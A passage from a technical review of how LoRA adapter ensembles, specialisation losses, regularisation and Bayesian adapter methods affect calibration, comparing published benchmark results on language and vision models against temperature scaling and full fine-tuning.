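This is always below 1/√3, or 0.577, so a correlation of 0.50 is a strong result. It shows that the ensemble disagreed more about molecules for which its predictions had larger errors. Halving every variance would leave the correlation unchanged, so it doesn't establish *POETS*'s conclusion that the ensemble is calibrated.

*POETS* uses disagreement to explore as well as to improve the average. It picks a member at random to generate each new answer, so a more diverse ensemble tries a wider range of answers. An ensemble that only answers questions doesn't get this benefit.

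Varying the training recipe can add diversity without withholding data. Sadrtdinov and colleagues drew a different learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs for each member, and gave each its own colour distortions. On SUN-397 with self-supervised pretraining, this raised ensemble accuracy from 65.77% to 66.51% for five networks fine-tuned from one pretrained model, while the average member's accuracy stayed at about 64.3%. The changes also helped ensembles of networks fine-tuned from five pretrained models, so most of the gap between the two kinds of ensemble remained.

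Farag and colleagues tried something similar by rotating and flipping the training images differently for each snapshot. On distorted cauliflower images, this improved both segmentation and calibration for the adapter snapshots. It also improved calibration for the full snapshots but made their segmentation worse. The comparison ensembles were trained without rotations or flips, so some of the improvement may come from members that handle distorted images better rather than from greater diversity.

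### Letting members specialise

All the methods so far train each member to do well on its own. Cordero-Encinar, Tyukin and Duncan (2026), in *Soft Specialists*, train adapters jointly, with a loss that can reward an answer even if only one member predicts it well. For S members and a right answer y, the loss is

ℓ_α = −(1/α) log[(1/S) Σₛ pₛ(y)^α]

with α between 0 and 1, plus a penalty that keeps the adapters close to a prior. As α approaches 0, the loss becomes the average member's NLL, as in ordinary training. At α = 1 it is the NLL of the arithmetic pool. The difference between these two is the arithmetic spread, so raising α gives spread more weight in training.

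The paper illustrates the effect with two training examples and three possible members. A generalist assigns a probability of 0.3 to the right answer on each example. Two specialists each assign the right answer 0.9 on one example and 0.01 on the other.

| Ensemble | Average member's NLL | Pool's NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Generalists only | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| One specialist of each kind | 2.36 | 0.79 |

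Ordinary training prefers the generalist, while training at α = 1 prefers the specialists. The preference changes at an α of about 0.56.

Training divides the examples among the members by weighting each member's gradient on an example by

wₛ = pₛ(y)^α / Σⱼ pⱼ(y)^α

A member learns more from an example if it already predicts the answer well. For a written answer, p is the product of many token probabilities, so small differences per token add up. If one of two adapters has a loss 0.05 nats per token lower on a 100-token answer, it gets 99.3% of the weight at α = 1, and the other learns almost nothing from the example. At α = 0.1, the weights are 62% and 38%.

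Specialisation changes what disagreement between members means. Suppose half the annotators answer a question with *a* and half with *b*. If two members both predict 50/50, all their uncertainty counts as aleatoric. If one member always predicts *a* and the other always predicts *b*, the pooled prediction is the same, but all the uncertainty counts as epistemic. At α = 1 both ensembles have the same loss, so training doesn't favour either, and the amount of disagreement is arbitrary. At α = 0.5, the loss is 0.69 for the ensemble whose members agree and 1.39 for the one whose members disagree.

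Cordero-Encinar and colleagues prove a general version of this. If some setting of the weights gives the true probabilities, then for α below 1 every member of the best ensemble also gives them. When no single model can fit the true probabilities, disagreement can lower the loss, and they interpret this disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. But part of it may reflect conflicts between annotators that more data would not resolve.

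On small datasets, the objective may also stop adding disagreement. An adapter trained for 20 epochs on 400 questions may give every training answer a probability near 1. Once all members do so, their weights are equal and the loss works like the ordinary training loss, even though the members may still be wrong about new questions.

### Why more disagreement can make an ensemble worse

Spread is defined so that the pool's loss equals the average member's loss minus the spread. A training change that raises the spread by 0.1 therefore improves the ensemble only if it raises the members' average loss by less than 0.1.

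Training members to disagree usefully is hard on questions they already answer well. Suppose five members each give the right answer to a two-way question a probability of 0.99, and a training term that rewards disagreement pushes one of them to 0.50. The spread rises from zero to 0.03, but the average member's loss rises from 0.01 to 0.15, and the pool's loss rises from 0.01 to 0.11. If all five had given 0.99 to the wrong answer, the same push would have cut the pool's loss from 4.61 to 2.23.

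With these numbers, the push helps if the members are wrong on more than about 4% of such questions. But it lowers the pooled confidence from 99% to 89% whether the answer is right or wrong, and temperature scaling with T = 2.2 would do the same to a single model. Disagreement added evenly to all questions therefore only lowers confidence, and it takes more compute than temperature scaling. To be more useful than temperature scaling, disagreement has to be greater where the members are wrong.

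*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) tested this trade-off on nearly 600 ensembles of classifiers. Methods that increased diversity at the expense of individual performance helped ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of large ones. Discouraging diversity often did not harm the ensembles of large networks. The example suggests that this is because large networks are confident and right on most inputs, where forced disagreement only does harm. The same is true of a fine-tuned language model on an easy task. On a hard task with few training examples, it makes many more confident errors, so extra diversity is more likely to help.

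### Regularisation and early stopping

Regularisation works in the opposite direction. It makes members better individually but more alike, because it pulls them all towards the same point.

A simple model shows by how much. Take one entry w of an adapter's correction BA, which starts at zero. Suppose member s would end at wₛ* without regularisation, and the training loss around that point has curvature h. A penalty of (λ/2)w² moves the member's solution to

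wₛ = [h / (h + λ)] wₛ*

and shrinks the differences between members by the same factor. At λ = h they are half as large. For similar predictions, spread grows with the square of these differences, so it falls to about a quarter. Early stopping has a similar effect. After t steps of size η, the member has covered only a fraction 1 − (1 − ηh)ᵗ of the distance to wₛ*.

A penalty on predictions, such as the one Wang and colleagues tested, also makes members more similar. In the *POETS* setting, a member that estimates a reward of rₛ(y) ends up with probabilities proportional to π_ref(y) exp[rₛ(y)/β]. If two members' reward estimates differ, doubling β halves the resulting differences between their log probabilities.

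An ensemble can improve even when the gain from averaging shrinks. Sadrtdinov and colleagues added a penalty that pulled the high-rate snapshots, which had drifted too far, towards the first fine-tuned network. The gain from averaging fell from 3.08 to 1.61 points, but the average member improved from 82.52% to 85.65% and the ensemble from 85.60% to 87.26%. A penalty that pulled the snapshots towards the pretrained weights made almost no difference at the strengths they tried. They chose the strengths on the test set, which slightly inflates both results.

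Losing disagreement harms uncertainty estimates more than it harms accuracy. With a very strong penalty, every member is a copy of the pretrained model, and disagreement is zero whether or not that model's answer is right. Weaker penalties remove some of the disagreement, and they remove the most in directions where the data constrain the weights least. Members keep 91% of their differences if h is ten times λ, but only 9% if h is a tenth of λ. If the penalty represents a normal prior, the posterior variance of w is 1/(h + λ), so a Bayesian would be most uncertain in those same directions, where h is small.

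In this simple model, a different penalty would correct the problem. Suppose each member's wₛ* varies with variance 1/h, as it would if every member trained on answers with its own added noise, and the penalty pulls each member towards its own random draw from the prior instead of towards zero. The variance of the members' solutions is then

(h² × 1/h + λ² × 1/λ) / (h + λ)² = 1/(h + λ)

which equals the posterior variance. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* builds on the same idea. Standard adapter training has no such random draw, since B starts at zero for every member and weight decay pulls it back there.

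## Do adapter ensembles improve calibration in language models?

Averaging the predictions of several adapters usually brings a language model's confidence closer to its accuracy than using one adapter does. The gain is often small compared with the overconfidence that remains. Temperature scaling usually reduces overconfidence more than averaging does, and it needs only one adapter.

### Results on LLaMA-13b

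In Wang and colleagues' LLaMA-13b experiments, ensembles of five adapters usually had higher accuracy and lower ECE than their average member, with or without regularisation. The paper shows most of these results as plots. It gives exact numbers for a comparison between five-adapter ensembles and a last-layer ensemble, whose members train only the output weights for the option letters.

| Dataset | ECE, adapters | ECE, last layer | NLL, adapters | NLL, last layer | Accuracy, adapters | Accuracy, last layer |
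|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 1.25 | 83% | 52% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 1.27 | 85% | 48% |
| ARC-easy | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 86% | 72% |
| ARC-challenge | 0.19 | 0.15 | 1.46 | 1.30 | 69% | 48% |
| MMLU social sciences | 0.28 | 0.19 | 2.72 | 1.47 | 60% | 46% |
| MMLU STEM | 0.40 | 0.25 | 4.04 | 1.72 | 41% | 32% |

The adapter ensemble is fairly well calibrated on CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, which have thousands of training questions, and badly calibrated on the MMLU subsets, which have about 400 each. On MMLU STEM it is right 41% of the time with an ECE of 0.40, so its average confidence is about 81%. Its NLL there is 4.04, far worse than the 1.39 it would get by assigning 25% to every option.

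That NLL also explains why averaging failed. If the questions the ensemble got right add almost nothing to the total, it gave the correct option a probability of about 0.1% on a typical question it got wrong. The ensemble averages the probabilities of five members, so none of them can have given the correct option more than about 0.5%, which means all five were confident that it was wrong.

Wang and colleagues don't state which regularisation setting produced these figures. It was probably the default, because they report that strong weight decay prevented such large NLLs. With step size γ and decay strength λ, each training step replaces B with

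B − γ(g + λB)

where g is the gradient after the optimiser has rescaled it. An entry of B stops growing when λB balances g. Rescaled gradients rarely go far above 1, so the entries of B can't grow much beyond 1/λ. The default strength of 0.01 puts this limit at 100, which has no practical effect. The strength of 1,000 that Wang and colleagues used for MMLU puts it at 0.001. Without the limit, an entry could move by about 0.05 over the thousand or so steps of a run on MMLU STEM.

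Decaying only the adapter's A matrix left the NLL high, probably because B could grow to compensate. Decaying both matrices caused a large drop in accuracy.

On several datasets the NLL rose steeply during training. Weight decay prevented this but ensembling alone did not, and combining the two consistently gave the lowest NLL. Weight decay usually lowered accuracy somewhat. Very early stopping or a strong penalty on predictions could eliminate the benefit of ensembling.

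The last-layer ensemble has a lower ECE than the adapter ensemble on four of the six datasets because it underfits. Its members can only reweight features that the pretrained model already computes, so they can't fit the training questions closely enough to become as overconfident as the adapters. Underfitting also makes them much less accurate. On CommonsenseQA the two ensembles have the same ECE, although the adapters are right 83% of the time and the last-layer members 52%.

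### How disagreement changes during fine-tuning

Balabanov and Linander trained five adapters on Mistral-7b for ten epochs, using CommonsenseQA or one of the two MMLU subsets, and tracked uncertainty at each epoch. They used learning rates 10 to 40 times lower than those of Wang and colleagues, which let them see more clearly when overfitting began. They also penalised the size of the correction BA and chose the penalty's strength on validation data.

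After a couple of epochs, the members' validation loss and ECE began to rise. Their accuracy barely fell, but they made their mistakes with more confidence.

On CommonsenseQA, the ensemble's validation loss was lowest after three epochs. At that point, many questions had low mutual information but moderate or high entropy, so the members made similar, uncertain predictions. With further training, the members assigned higher probabilities to different answers. Averaging therefore helped most late in training, when the ensemble's loss was clearly below that of a single member.

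Balabanov and Linander expect the true posterior to have almost no mutual information on validation questions like those in the training set. They interpret a high value as a sign that the questions are unfamiliar to the ensemble. But the training data were the same at every epoch, so the rise in mutual information across epochs can't come from a change in the information available in the data. How much the ensemble members disagree also depends on when training stops.

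On the MMLU subsets, five adapters did not do significantly better than one. Balabanov and Linander attribute this to the small training sets, which the members overfit before learning anything general. Another possible reason is that the members hardly differed. For MMLU, the learning rate was a fortieth of the one Wang and colleagues used, and the penalty was ten times as strong as for CommonsenseQA.

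### Bayesian methods that use one adapter

Several methods try to get the benefits of averaging from a single training run by replacing the adapter's fixed weights with a probability distribution.

Laplace-LoRA, which Yang and colleagues published in 2024, starts from a trained adapter and fits a normal distribution around its weights. The covariance is (F + λI)⁻¹, where F measures how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights, λ is the strength of the prior and I is the identity matrix. The variance is therefore large in directions where changing the weights raises the loss only a little. The method then approximates the logits as a linear function of the weights, so it can sample logits directly instead of running the network again for each sample of the weights.

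BLoB learns the distribution during training. It gives each entry of A a mean and a standard deviation, and computes the weights as

W = W₀ + B(A_μ + A_σ ⊙ ε)

where A_μ holds the means, A_σ the standard deviations, and ε fresh random noise from a standard normal distribution. Every training step uses a new ε, so the adapter has to work despite the noise. A KL penalty keeps the distribution close to a prior, which stops training from simply reducing the noise to zero.

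ScalaBL works the same way as BLoB but makes far fewer parameters random. It computes W = W₀ + B diag(s)A, where only the vector s is random and its length equals the adapter's rank. For a rank-8 adapter on a matrix with 5,120 inputs, ScalaBL learns eight standard deviations, compared with 40,960 for BLoB.

Training-free Bayesianization (TFB) adds noise to A after ordinary training. A single number sets the noise level for all layers. TFB searches for the highest level that keeps the loss on a reference dataset almost unchanged.

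All four methods sample around one solution, so their samples should vary less than separately trained adapters. Mühlematter and colleagues compared an ensemble with Laplace-LoRA on SST-2, a task of classifying film-review sentences as positive or negative, using the language model BERT. They used rank-64 adapters and about 67,000 training sentences.

| Method | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Single adapter | 0.059 | 0.292 |
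| Laplace-LoRA | 0.036 | 0.247 |
| Eight adapters | 0.038 | 0.208 |

The ECE difference between Laplace-LoRA and the ensemble is negligible because SST-2 has only 872 validation sentences, so chance alone can shift accuracy by about a percentage point. The ensemble had clearly lower NLL and higher accuracy. In this implementation, its inference was more than ten times faster than Laplace-LoRA's.

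*HypeLoRA* (2026) compared single adapters with full fine-tuning on RoBERTa-large. The adapters had lower ECE on two language tasks, and full fine-tuning had lower ECE on two others, including SST-2. The ensemble's advantage over one adapter on SST-2 therefore does not mean that adapters are better calibrated than full fine-tuning on that task.

Supporters of Bayesian methods also point to the memory needed to train an ensemble. Lin and colleagues report that their own method, Bayesian-LoRA, needs 1.003 times the peak training memory of an ordinary adapter, compared with three times for a three-member ensemble. But the ensemble needs that much only if its members train at the same time. Training them one after another takes three times as long as training one adapter but needs no more memory.

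### The Bayesian Adaptation Gym

The broadest current comparison is the Bayesian Adaptation Gym, in which Samplawski and colleagues tested ensembles, temperature scaling and all four Bayesian methods on the same models and datasets. They put rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices and the output layer of Qwen3 models. For methods that combine several members or samples, they averaged ten. Every result is a mean over four seeds, and ECE uses 15 bins. Four of the benchmark's five authors also developed ScalaBL.

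The table shows results for the 4-billion-weight model on three sets of science questions.

| Method | ECE, ARC-Easy | ECE, ARC-Challenge | ECE, OpenBookQA | NLL, ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adapter | 0.039 | 0.100 | 0.073 | 1.002 |
| Ten adapters | 0.032 | 0.076 | 0.062 | 0.738 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.018 | 0.026 | 0.039 | 0.373 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.317 | 0.319 | 0.087 | 0.717 |
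| BLoB | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.034 | 0.351 |
| TFB | 0.025 | 0.071 | 0.050 | 0.627 |
| ScalaBL | 0.021 | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.416 |

The ensemble lowered the single adapter's ECE by 15% to 24%, while temperature scaling lowered it by 47% to 74%. Temperature scaling also had a lower ECE than the ensemble in 14 of 15 comparisons on these datasets across five models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. The exception was the largest model on OpenBookQA, where the ensemble had an ECE of 0.023, against 0.031 for temperature scaling, and was also more accurate (95.7% against 94.6%).

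Laplace-LoRA's very high ECE on the two ARC sets comes from underconfidence. On ARC-Easy, it is right 94.7% of the time, but its average confidence is about 63%. Samplawski and colleagues found that its results were inconsistent across datasets and that it used far more memory than the other methods.

BLoB and ScalaBL beat the ensemble even though they sample around one solution, probably because they add noise during training, which makes it harder for the adapter to overfit the training questions. The ensemble averages adapters that have already overfitted, and TFB adds noise to one overfitted adapter. The two have similar results here.

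### Tasks with more to learn

These three datasets are a weak test of fine-tuning because Qwen3 can already answer most of the questions. On ARC-Challenge, fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-weight model's accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. Samplawski and colleagues argue that Bayesian fine-tuning on such data is mostly a compute-intensive way to calibrate a model. Papers still use these datasets, including one by Zhang and colleagues from July 2026.

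Winogrande, a task of filling in a blank in a sentence, leaves more room for improvement. Fine-tuning on 640 examples raised the same model's accuracy from 51.1% to 76.0%. Winogrande also has training sets of several sizes with a shared test set, so the methods can be compared as training data increases. The table gives each method's NLL.

| Method | 160 examples | 640 examples | 2,558 examples | 10,234 examples |
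|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adapter | 3.030 | 2.614 | 1.415 | 0.362 |
| Ten adapters | 2.540 | 1.803 | 0.738 | 0.358 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.636 | 0.583 | 0.516 | 0.369 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.652 | 0.605 | 0.466 | 0.338 |
| BLoB | 0.722 | 0.613 | 0.439 | 0.356 |
| TFB | 2.060 | 1.867 | 0.993 | 0.361 |
| ScalaBL | 0.803 | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.390 |

With 640 examples, the ensemble is right 76% of the time, but its NLL is 1.803 because it is very confident when it is wrong. Giving each answer a 50% probability would give an NLL of 0.693 on this task. With 10,234 examples, the methods are nearly equal.

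The ensemble did best with the 14-billion-parameter model and 2,558 examples. Its NLL of 0.360 and Brier score of 0.219 were the lowest of any method, compared with 0.491 and 0.260 for temperature scaling. Some of this lead may come from the benchmark's training setup, since the ensemble members seem to have fitted some tasks less closely than the adapters trained alone did.

Very low ECEs on Winogrande can be misleading. With the smallest model and 640 examples, BLoB has an ECE of 0.016 and the ensemble 0.283. But BLoB's accuracy is 50.1%, no better than guessing, while the ensemble's is 57.3%.

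Models also have room to improve on SymbolicRegressionQA, the task with plotted curves; Circuit Logic, where the model works out whether a circuit's output is true or false; and SLAKE, which has yes-or-no questions about medical scans. SymbolicRegressionQA and Circuit Logic have 10,000 training examples each, and SLAKE has 1,681. All results are for models with 8 billion weights.

| Method | Circuit Logic, ECE | Circuit Logic, NLL | SymbolicRegressionQA, ECE | SymbolicRegressionQA, NLL | SLAKE, ECE | SLAKE, NLL |
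|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adapter | 0.027 | 0.294 | 0.016 | 0.092 | 0.100 | 0.980 |
| Ten adapters | 0.034 | 0.314 | 0.014 | 0.132 | 0.082 | 0.716 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.018 | 0.292 | 0.014 | 0.090 | 0.032 | 0.270 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.055 | 0.318 | 0.015 | 0.093 | 0.109 | 0.320 |
| BLoB | 0.032 | 0.311 | 0.011 | 0.102 | 0.049 | 0.276 |
| TFB | 0.076 | 0.373 | 0.018 | 0.091 | 0.081 | 0.582 |
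| ScalaBL | 0.058 | 0.356 | 0.026 | 0.141 | 0.037 | 0.265 |

On the two large datasets, the single adapter is already well calibrated, and no averaging method improves its NLL by more than 0.001. The model learned a lot from fine-tuning on these tasks, but two passes over the data left little overconfidence to correct. On SLAKE, where training took about 12 passes, the ensemble helps, but temperature scaling, BLoB and ScalaBL help much more.

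### What is a fair baseline?

Samplawski and colleagues conclude that someone who mainly wants a well-calibrated classifier should probably collect a validation set and use temperature scaling. They find Bayesian methods most useful when the pretrained model has little information about a task and training data are scarce. Their results support this advice, but the researchers compared a single adapter whose temperature was fitted on held-out data with an ensemble that had no temperature scaling.

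The benchmark does not include a temperature-scaled ensemble, so it doesn't show whether one would outperform a temperature-scaled single adapter. It might, because averaging can improve the answers themselves, which temperature scaling can't do. On the math problems of MathVerse, averaging ten adapters raised accuracy from 51.3% to 57.1%. The ensemble's NLL was still 1.849, compared with 1.136 for the temperature-scaled single adapter and 1.386 for a uniform guess, so much of its loss is probably overconfidence that fitting a temperature to the ensemble would remove. Its Brier score was already close to that of the scaled adapter (0.639 against 0.615).

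Temperature scaling also needs labelled questions that the adapter has not trained on. For Winogrande, Samplawski and colleagues used 30,164, which is 47 times the 640 examples in the small training set. Most of those labels would be better used for training. Increasing the training set from 640 to 10,234 examples lowered the 8-billion-weight model's NLL to 0.362 without any correction, while training on 640 examples and then applying temperature scaling only lowered it to 0.583. But temperature scaling fits only one number, which takes far fewer labels. The 299 validation questions in ARC-Challenge were enough to cut the 4-billion-weight model's ECE from 0.100 to 0.026.

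The held-out questions must also resemble the ones the model will face. On the largest Winogrande training set, temperature scaling made both ECE and NLL worse for all five model sizes. Temperature scaling fits only one number, which can't have overfitted to 30,164 questions, so the likely cause is a difference between the test questions and the validation questions, which came from Winogrande's extra-large training set. The ensemble, which needed no validation data, had a lower ECE than temperature scaling for all five models.

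Training length also affects the comparison. The benchmark trains for a fixed number of steps, which amounts to 125 passes over the smallest Winogrande set and 18 over ARC-Challenge. A practitioner with validation data would probably stop much earlier. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, for example, trains its five adapters for one epoch. Long training makes a single adapter look worse, but it also makes the ensemble's members badly overconfident.

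Better regularisation could help both ensembles and single adapters. The benchmark includes a single adapter with weight decay of 0.01, which had almost no effect, as Wang and colleagues had found on LLaMA-13b. It does not include the much stronger decay they applied to the B matrix, with or without ensembling. Wang and colleagues did not compare their regularised ensembles with temperature scaling. Neither set of experiments therefore shows whether several well-regularised adapters beat one well-regularised adapter with a fitted temperature.

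A fair comparison should also count compute, as *Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos* (2026) does for language-model classifiers. Ten adapters need ten passes per question, and that compute could instead run a larger model. One pass through the 14-billion-weight Qwen3 takes roughly a third of the compute of ten passes through the 4-billion-weight version.

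| Results on ARC-Challenge | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten adapters, 4 billion weights | 89.1% | 0.076 | 0.738 |
| One adapter, 14 billion weights | 93.5% | 0.057 | 0.544 |
| One adapter, 14 billion weights, temperature scaling | 93.5% | 0.019 | 0.219 |

The single large adapter also beats the ensemble of small ones on all three measures for ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA. It needs more memory, so users whose hardware can't hold the larger model can still use the ensemble.

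## Do adapter ensembles improve calibration in vision models?

The main evidence on images comes from Mühlematter and colleagues, whose adapter ensembles were much better calibrated than ensembles of fully fine-tuned networks. Averaging explains part of that advantage, but a large part comes from freezing the pretrained weights, which also improves the calibration of a single network. Two independent tests, from 2025 and 2026, did not reproduce the advantage.

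### Design and main results

Mühlematter and colleagues used a Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and processes them with attention layers, as a language model does with tokens. The model has 86 million weights, 12 layers and patches of 32 by 32 pixels. Each ensemble member has its own last layer and its own adapters on the four attention matrices.

All members train together, and the software copies each batch of images to every member, so they differ only in their initial weights. With 16 members, one pass over CIFAR-100 takes about as long as training 16 full networks one after another. But when classifying new images, the ensemble needs only 2.3 GB of memory and 15 milliseconds per image, while 16 full networks need about 22 GB and 83 milliseconds.

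The two most realistic datasets are HAM10000, which has 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, and iNaturalist 2017, which has 675,170 photographs of species. The HAM10000 ensembles have 16 members with adapters of rank 4, and their results are averages over five runs. The iNaturalist ensembles have four members with adapters of rank 64, and their results are averages over three runs.

| Method | HAM10000 accuracy | HAM10000 ECE | HAM10000 NLL | iNaturalist accuracy | iNaturalist ECE | iNaturalist NLL |
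|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, all weights trained | 84.1% | 0.139 | 1.138 | 42.6% | 0.293 | 1.054 |
| Single adapter | 83.2% | 0.085 | 0.569 | 47.7% | 0.096 | 0.662 |
| Full fine-tuning ensemble | 85.8% | 0.105 | 0.536 | 49.6% | 0.199 | 0.716 |
| Adapter ensemble | 88.0% | 0.037 | 0.342 | 49.3% | 0.045 | 0.610 |

The NLL values for iNaturalist need caution, because the Brier scores reported with them are impossibly low. When a model's top answer is wrong, the right answer has a probability of at most 0.5, so the Brier score for that image is at least 0.5. A single adapter is wrong on 52.3% of the images, so its average Brier score must be at least 0.26, but the reported value is 0.166. The other methods' scores are also too low to be possible. Estimates of how much the members vary on iNaturalist are therefore unreliable if they use these scores.

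### How much comes from adapters and how much from averaging?

Going from a single fully fine-tuned network to an adapter ensemble changes two things at once. The single adapter lets us separate them.

| Change in ECE | HAM10000 | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| From single network to single adapter | −0.054 (53%) | −0.197 (79%) |
| From single adapter to adapter ensemble | −0.048 (47%) | −0.051 (21%) |
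| Total | −0.102 | −0.248 |

Each step's share of the improvement depends on the order of the steps. If we average full networks before switching to adapters, averaging accounts for 33% of the improvement on HAM10000 and 38% on iNaturalist. The switch to adapters accounts for more than half in either order.

Even a single adapter is better calibrated than the full fine-tuning ensemble on both datasets, although it needs only one pass per image. Its ECE is lower by 0.020 on HAM10000 and by 0.103 on iNaturalist. The adapter ensemble's ECE is lower than the full fine-tuning ensemble's by 0.068 on HAM10000 and by 0.154 on iNaturalist.

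On HAM10000, the accuracy gain came from averaging. Switching to an adapter lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, and averaging 16 adapters then raised it by 4.8. Averaging 16 full networks raised it by only 1.7. The adapter ensemble was therefore more accurate on skin lesions as well as better calibrated. On iNaturalist, switching to an adapter added 5.1 points and averaging added 1.6.

Neither using an adapter instead of a full network nor averaging several adapters always improves calibration. On CIFAR-100, a single adapter was already well calibrated, and averaging made the predictions underconfident. ESC-50 contains environmental sounds, which are given to the network as images of their frequencies over time. On this dataset, a single adapter had a slightly higher ECE than a single full network (0.043 against 0.039), and averaging eight adapters lowered it to 0.021.

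### Trainable weights, rank and backbone size

Freezing the pretrained weights seems to matter more for calibration than the adapters themselves. When Mühlematter and colleagues trained the pretrained weights along with the adapters on iNaturalist, a single model's ECE rose from 0.096 to 0.271, close to the 0.293 of ordinary full fine-tuning, and the ensemble's rose from 0.045 to 0.249. As with the last-layer ensembles of LLaMA-13b, training fewer weights limits overconfidence.

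Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, found the same with a different restriction. They applied singular value decomposition to each weight matrix, froze the singular vectors and trained only the singular values. A single network trained this way had a lower ECE than a fully fine-tuned one on all four of their image datasets. On CIFAR-100, for example, the ECE was 0.011 instead of 0.062.

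Rank has a similar effect, since a higher rank means more trainable weights. On HAM10000, raising the rank improved the ensemble's accuracy but worsened its calibration. Adding adapters to the feed-forward layers did the same: with eight members, accuracy rose from 87.5% to 90.1% and ECE from 0.041 to 0.077. On CIFAR-100, higher ranks improved both accuracy and calibration over the range tested, because the ensemble was underconfident and more capacity raised its confidence.

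On CIFAR-100, raising a single adapter's rank from 8 to 128 lowered its accuracy from 79.6% to 77.0% and worsened its ECE from 0.014 to 0.080. The rank-128 adapter has 9.5 million trainable weights, almost as many as the 16-member ensemble's 10.7 million, so the number of trainable weights doesn't explain the ensemble's higher accuracy. Mühlematter and colleagues recommend starting with a rank of 4 to 8 and raising it only if accuracy stops improving and calibration holds.

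They also varied the size of the pretrained model on HAM10000.

| Weights | Patch width | Accuracy, full ensemble | Accuracy, adapters | ECE, full ensemble | ECE, adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 16 pixels | 90.4% | 88.9% | 0.069 | 0.025 |
| 22 million | 16 pixels | 91.5% | 90.4% | 0.061 | 0.047 |
| 86 million | 32 pixels | 85.8% | 88.0% | 0.105 | 0.037 |

They conclude that the adapters' advantage grows with model size. But the largest model also uses larger patches, so it divides each image into a quarter as many patches, and it is the least accurate of the three with every method. Between the two models with the same patch size, the adapters' lead in ECE shrinks from 0.044 to 0.014 as the model grows, and the full ensemble is more accurate at both sizes. These results don't establish a trend with size.

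### Why did BatchEnsemble do poorly?

BatchEnsemble, which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2020, is an older way to build an ensemble around shared weights. Member i uses the matrix

Wᵢ = W ⊙ (sᵢrᵢᵀ)

where W is the shared matrix, sᵢ and rᵢ are vectors that belong to the member, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. In effect, each member rescales the layer's inputs by rᵢ and its outputs by sᵢ. Unlike in an adapter ensemble, W trains along with the vectors.

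In Mühlematter and colleagues' tests, BatchEnsemble was less accurate than a single fully fine-tuned network (68.8% vs. 76.6% on CIFAR-100 and 76.8% vs. 84.1% on HAM10000). Its ECE and NLL were better than the single network's on both datasets but worse than the adapter ensemble's. Mühlematter and colleagues suggest that rank-one factors are too limited, that training W disrupts the pretrained features, and that the different initial weights may also matter.

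To test the role of multiplication, they added the rank-one matrix to W instead. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy from 88.5% to 91.7%, but a single network reached 92.8% and the adapter ensemble 95.6%. The additive version still trains W, so rank may explain little of the remaining gap.

The initial weights could explain much of the loss. Mühlematter and colleagues drew the entries of sᵢ and rᵢ from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 0.02, so each member starts with its adapted pretrained weights off by about 20%. By contrast, a model with a new adapter starts out identical to the pretrained model.

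BatchEnsemble's results were different on other transformers. Turkoglu and colleagues found it better than a single network on CIFAR-100 in both accuracy (82.9% against 82.1%) and ECE (0.029 against 0.062). On photographs of pet breeds, where training lasted only about 200 steps, its ECE was 0.487. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (Gabetni, Curci and colleagues, 2025) found it almost indistinguishable from a single network on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. BatchEnsemble's poor results therefore depend on the training setup and not only on the use of transformers.

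### How strong was the full fine-tuning baseline?

The adapters had some advantages in tuning. Mühlematter and colleagues generally chose the rank to favour calibration, and the initial scale of A partly for its low ECE on CIFAR-100. They describe no search over learning rates, weight decay or training length for the full networks on images. Adapters and full networks used the same learning rate within each image dataset.

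That learning rate was probably too high for the full networks, or training went on too long. On HAM10000, they were trained for 65 passes over about 8,000 images. The single full network was right 84% of the time, but its ECE implies an average confidence of about 98%. A lower learning rate or earlier stopping might have reduced this overconfidence.

The two tasks with separate tuning support this suspicion. On the environmental sounds, the best learning rate for adapters was five times the best rate for full networks. When each method used its own best rate, the ensembles were almost equal, with an ECE of 0.021 and an NLL of 0.328 for the adapters and 0.027 and 0.322 for the full networks. On the SST-2 film reviews, the adapter ensemble was somewhat better calibrated (0.038 against 0.047) but slightly less accurate.

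Temperature scaling also removes the difference in ECE on CIFAR-100. At the best temperature tested for each, the adapter ensemble had an ECE of 0.018 and the full ensemble 0.019. The adapter ensemble still had a much better NLL (0.557 against 0.718, at the best temperatures for NLL), so its predictions carried more information about the right class. There is no such test for HAM10000 or iNaturalist.

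Another problem is that Mühlematter and colleagues split HAM10000 by image, without grouping photographs of the same lesion or patient or removing near-duplicates. Related photographs may therefore appear in both the training and test sets, which would make every method look more accurate than it would be on new patients. The overlap probably doesn't explain the adapters' lead, since full networks can memorise training images more easily and should benefit at least as much. But the ECE of 0.037 is a poor guide to how well calibrated the ensemble would be in a clinic.

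### Tests by other groups

Farag and colleagues note that other work on adapter ensembles in vision has mostly covered single tasks such as depth estimation. Three later papers compare adapter ensembles with full ensembles on standard image datasets. The paper by Turkoglu and colleagues shares several authors with the original study, so it is not an independent replication. The other two, by Gabetni and colleagues and by Suteu and Şerban (*Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation*, 2026), are independent. Gabetni and colleagues test ensembles of three members, and the others test ensembles of four.

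| Test | Accuracy, single network | Accuracy, full ensemble | Accuracy, adapters | ECE, single network | ECE, full ensemble | ECE, adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkoglu: flowers | 86.3% | 91.5% | 94.6% | 0.039 | 0.009 | 0.011 |
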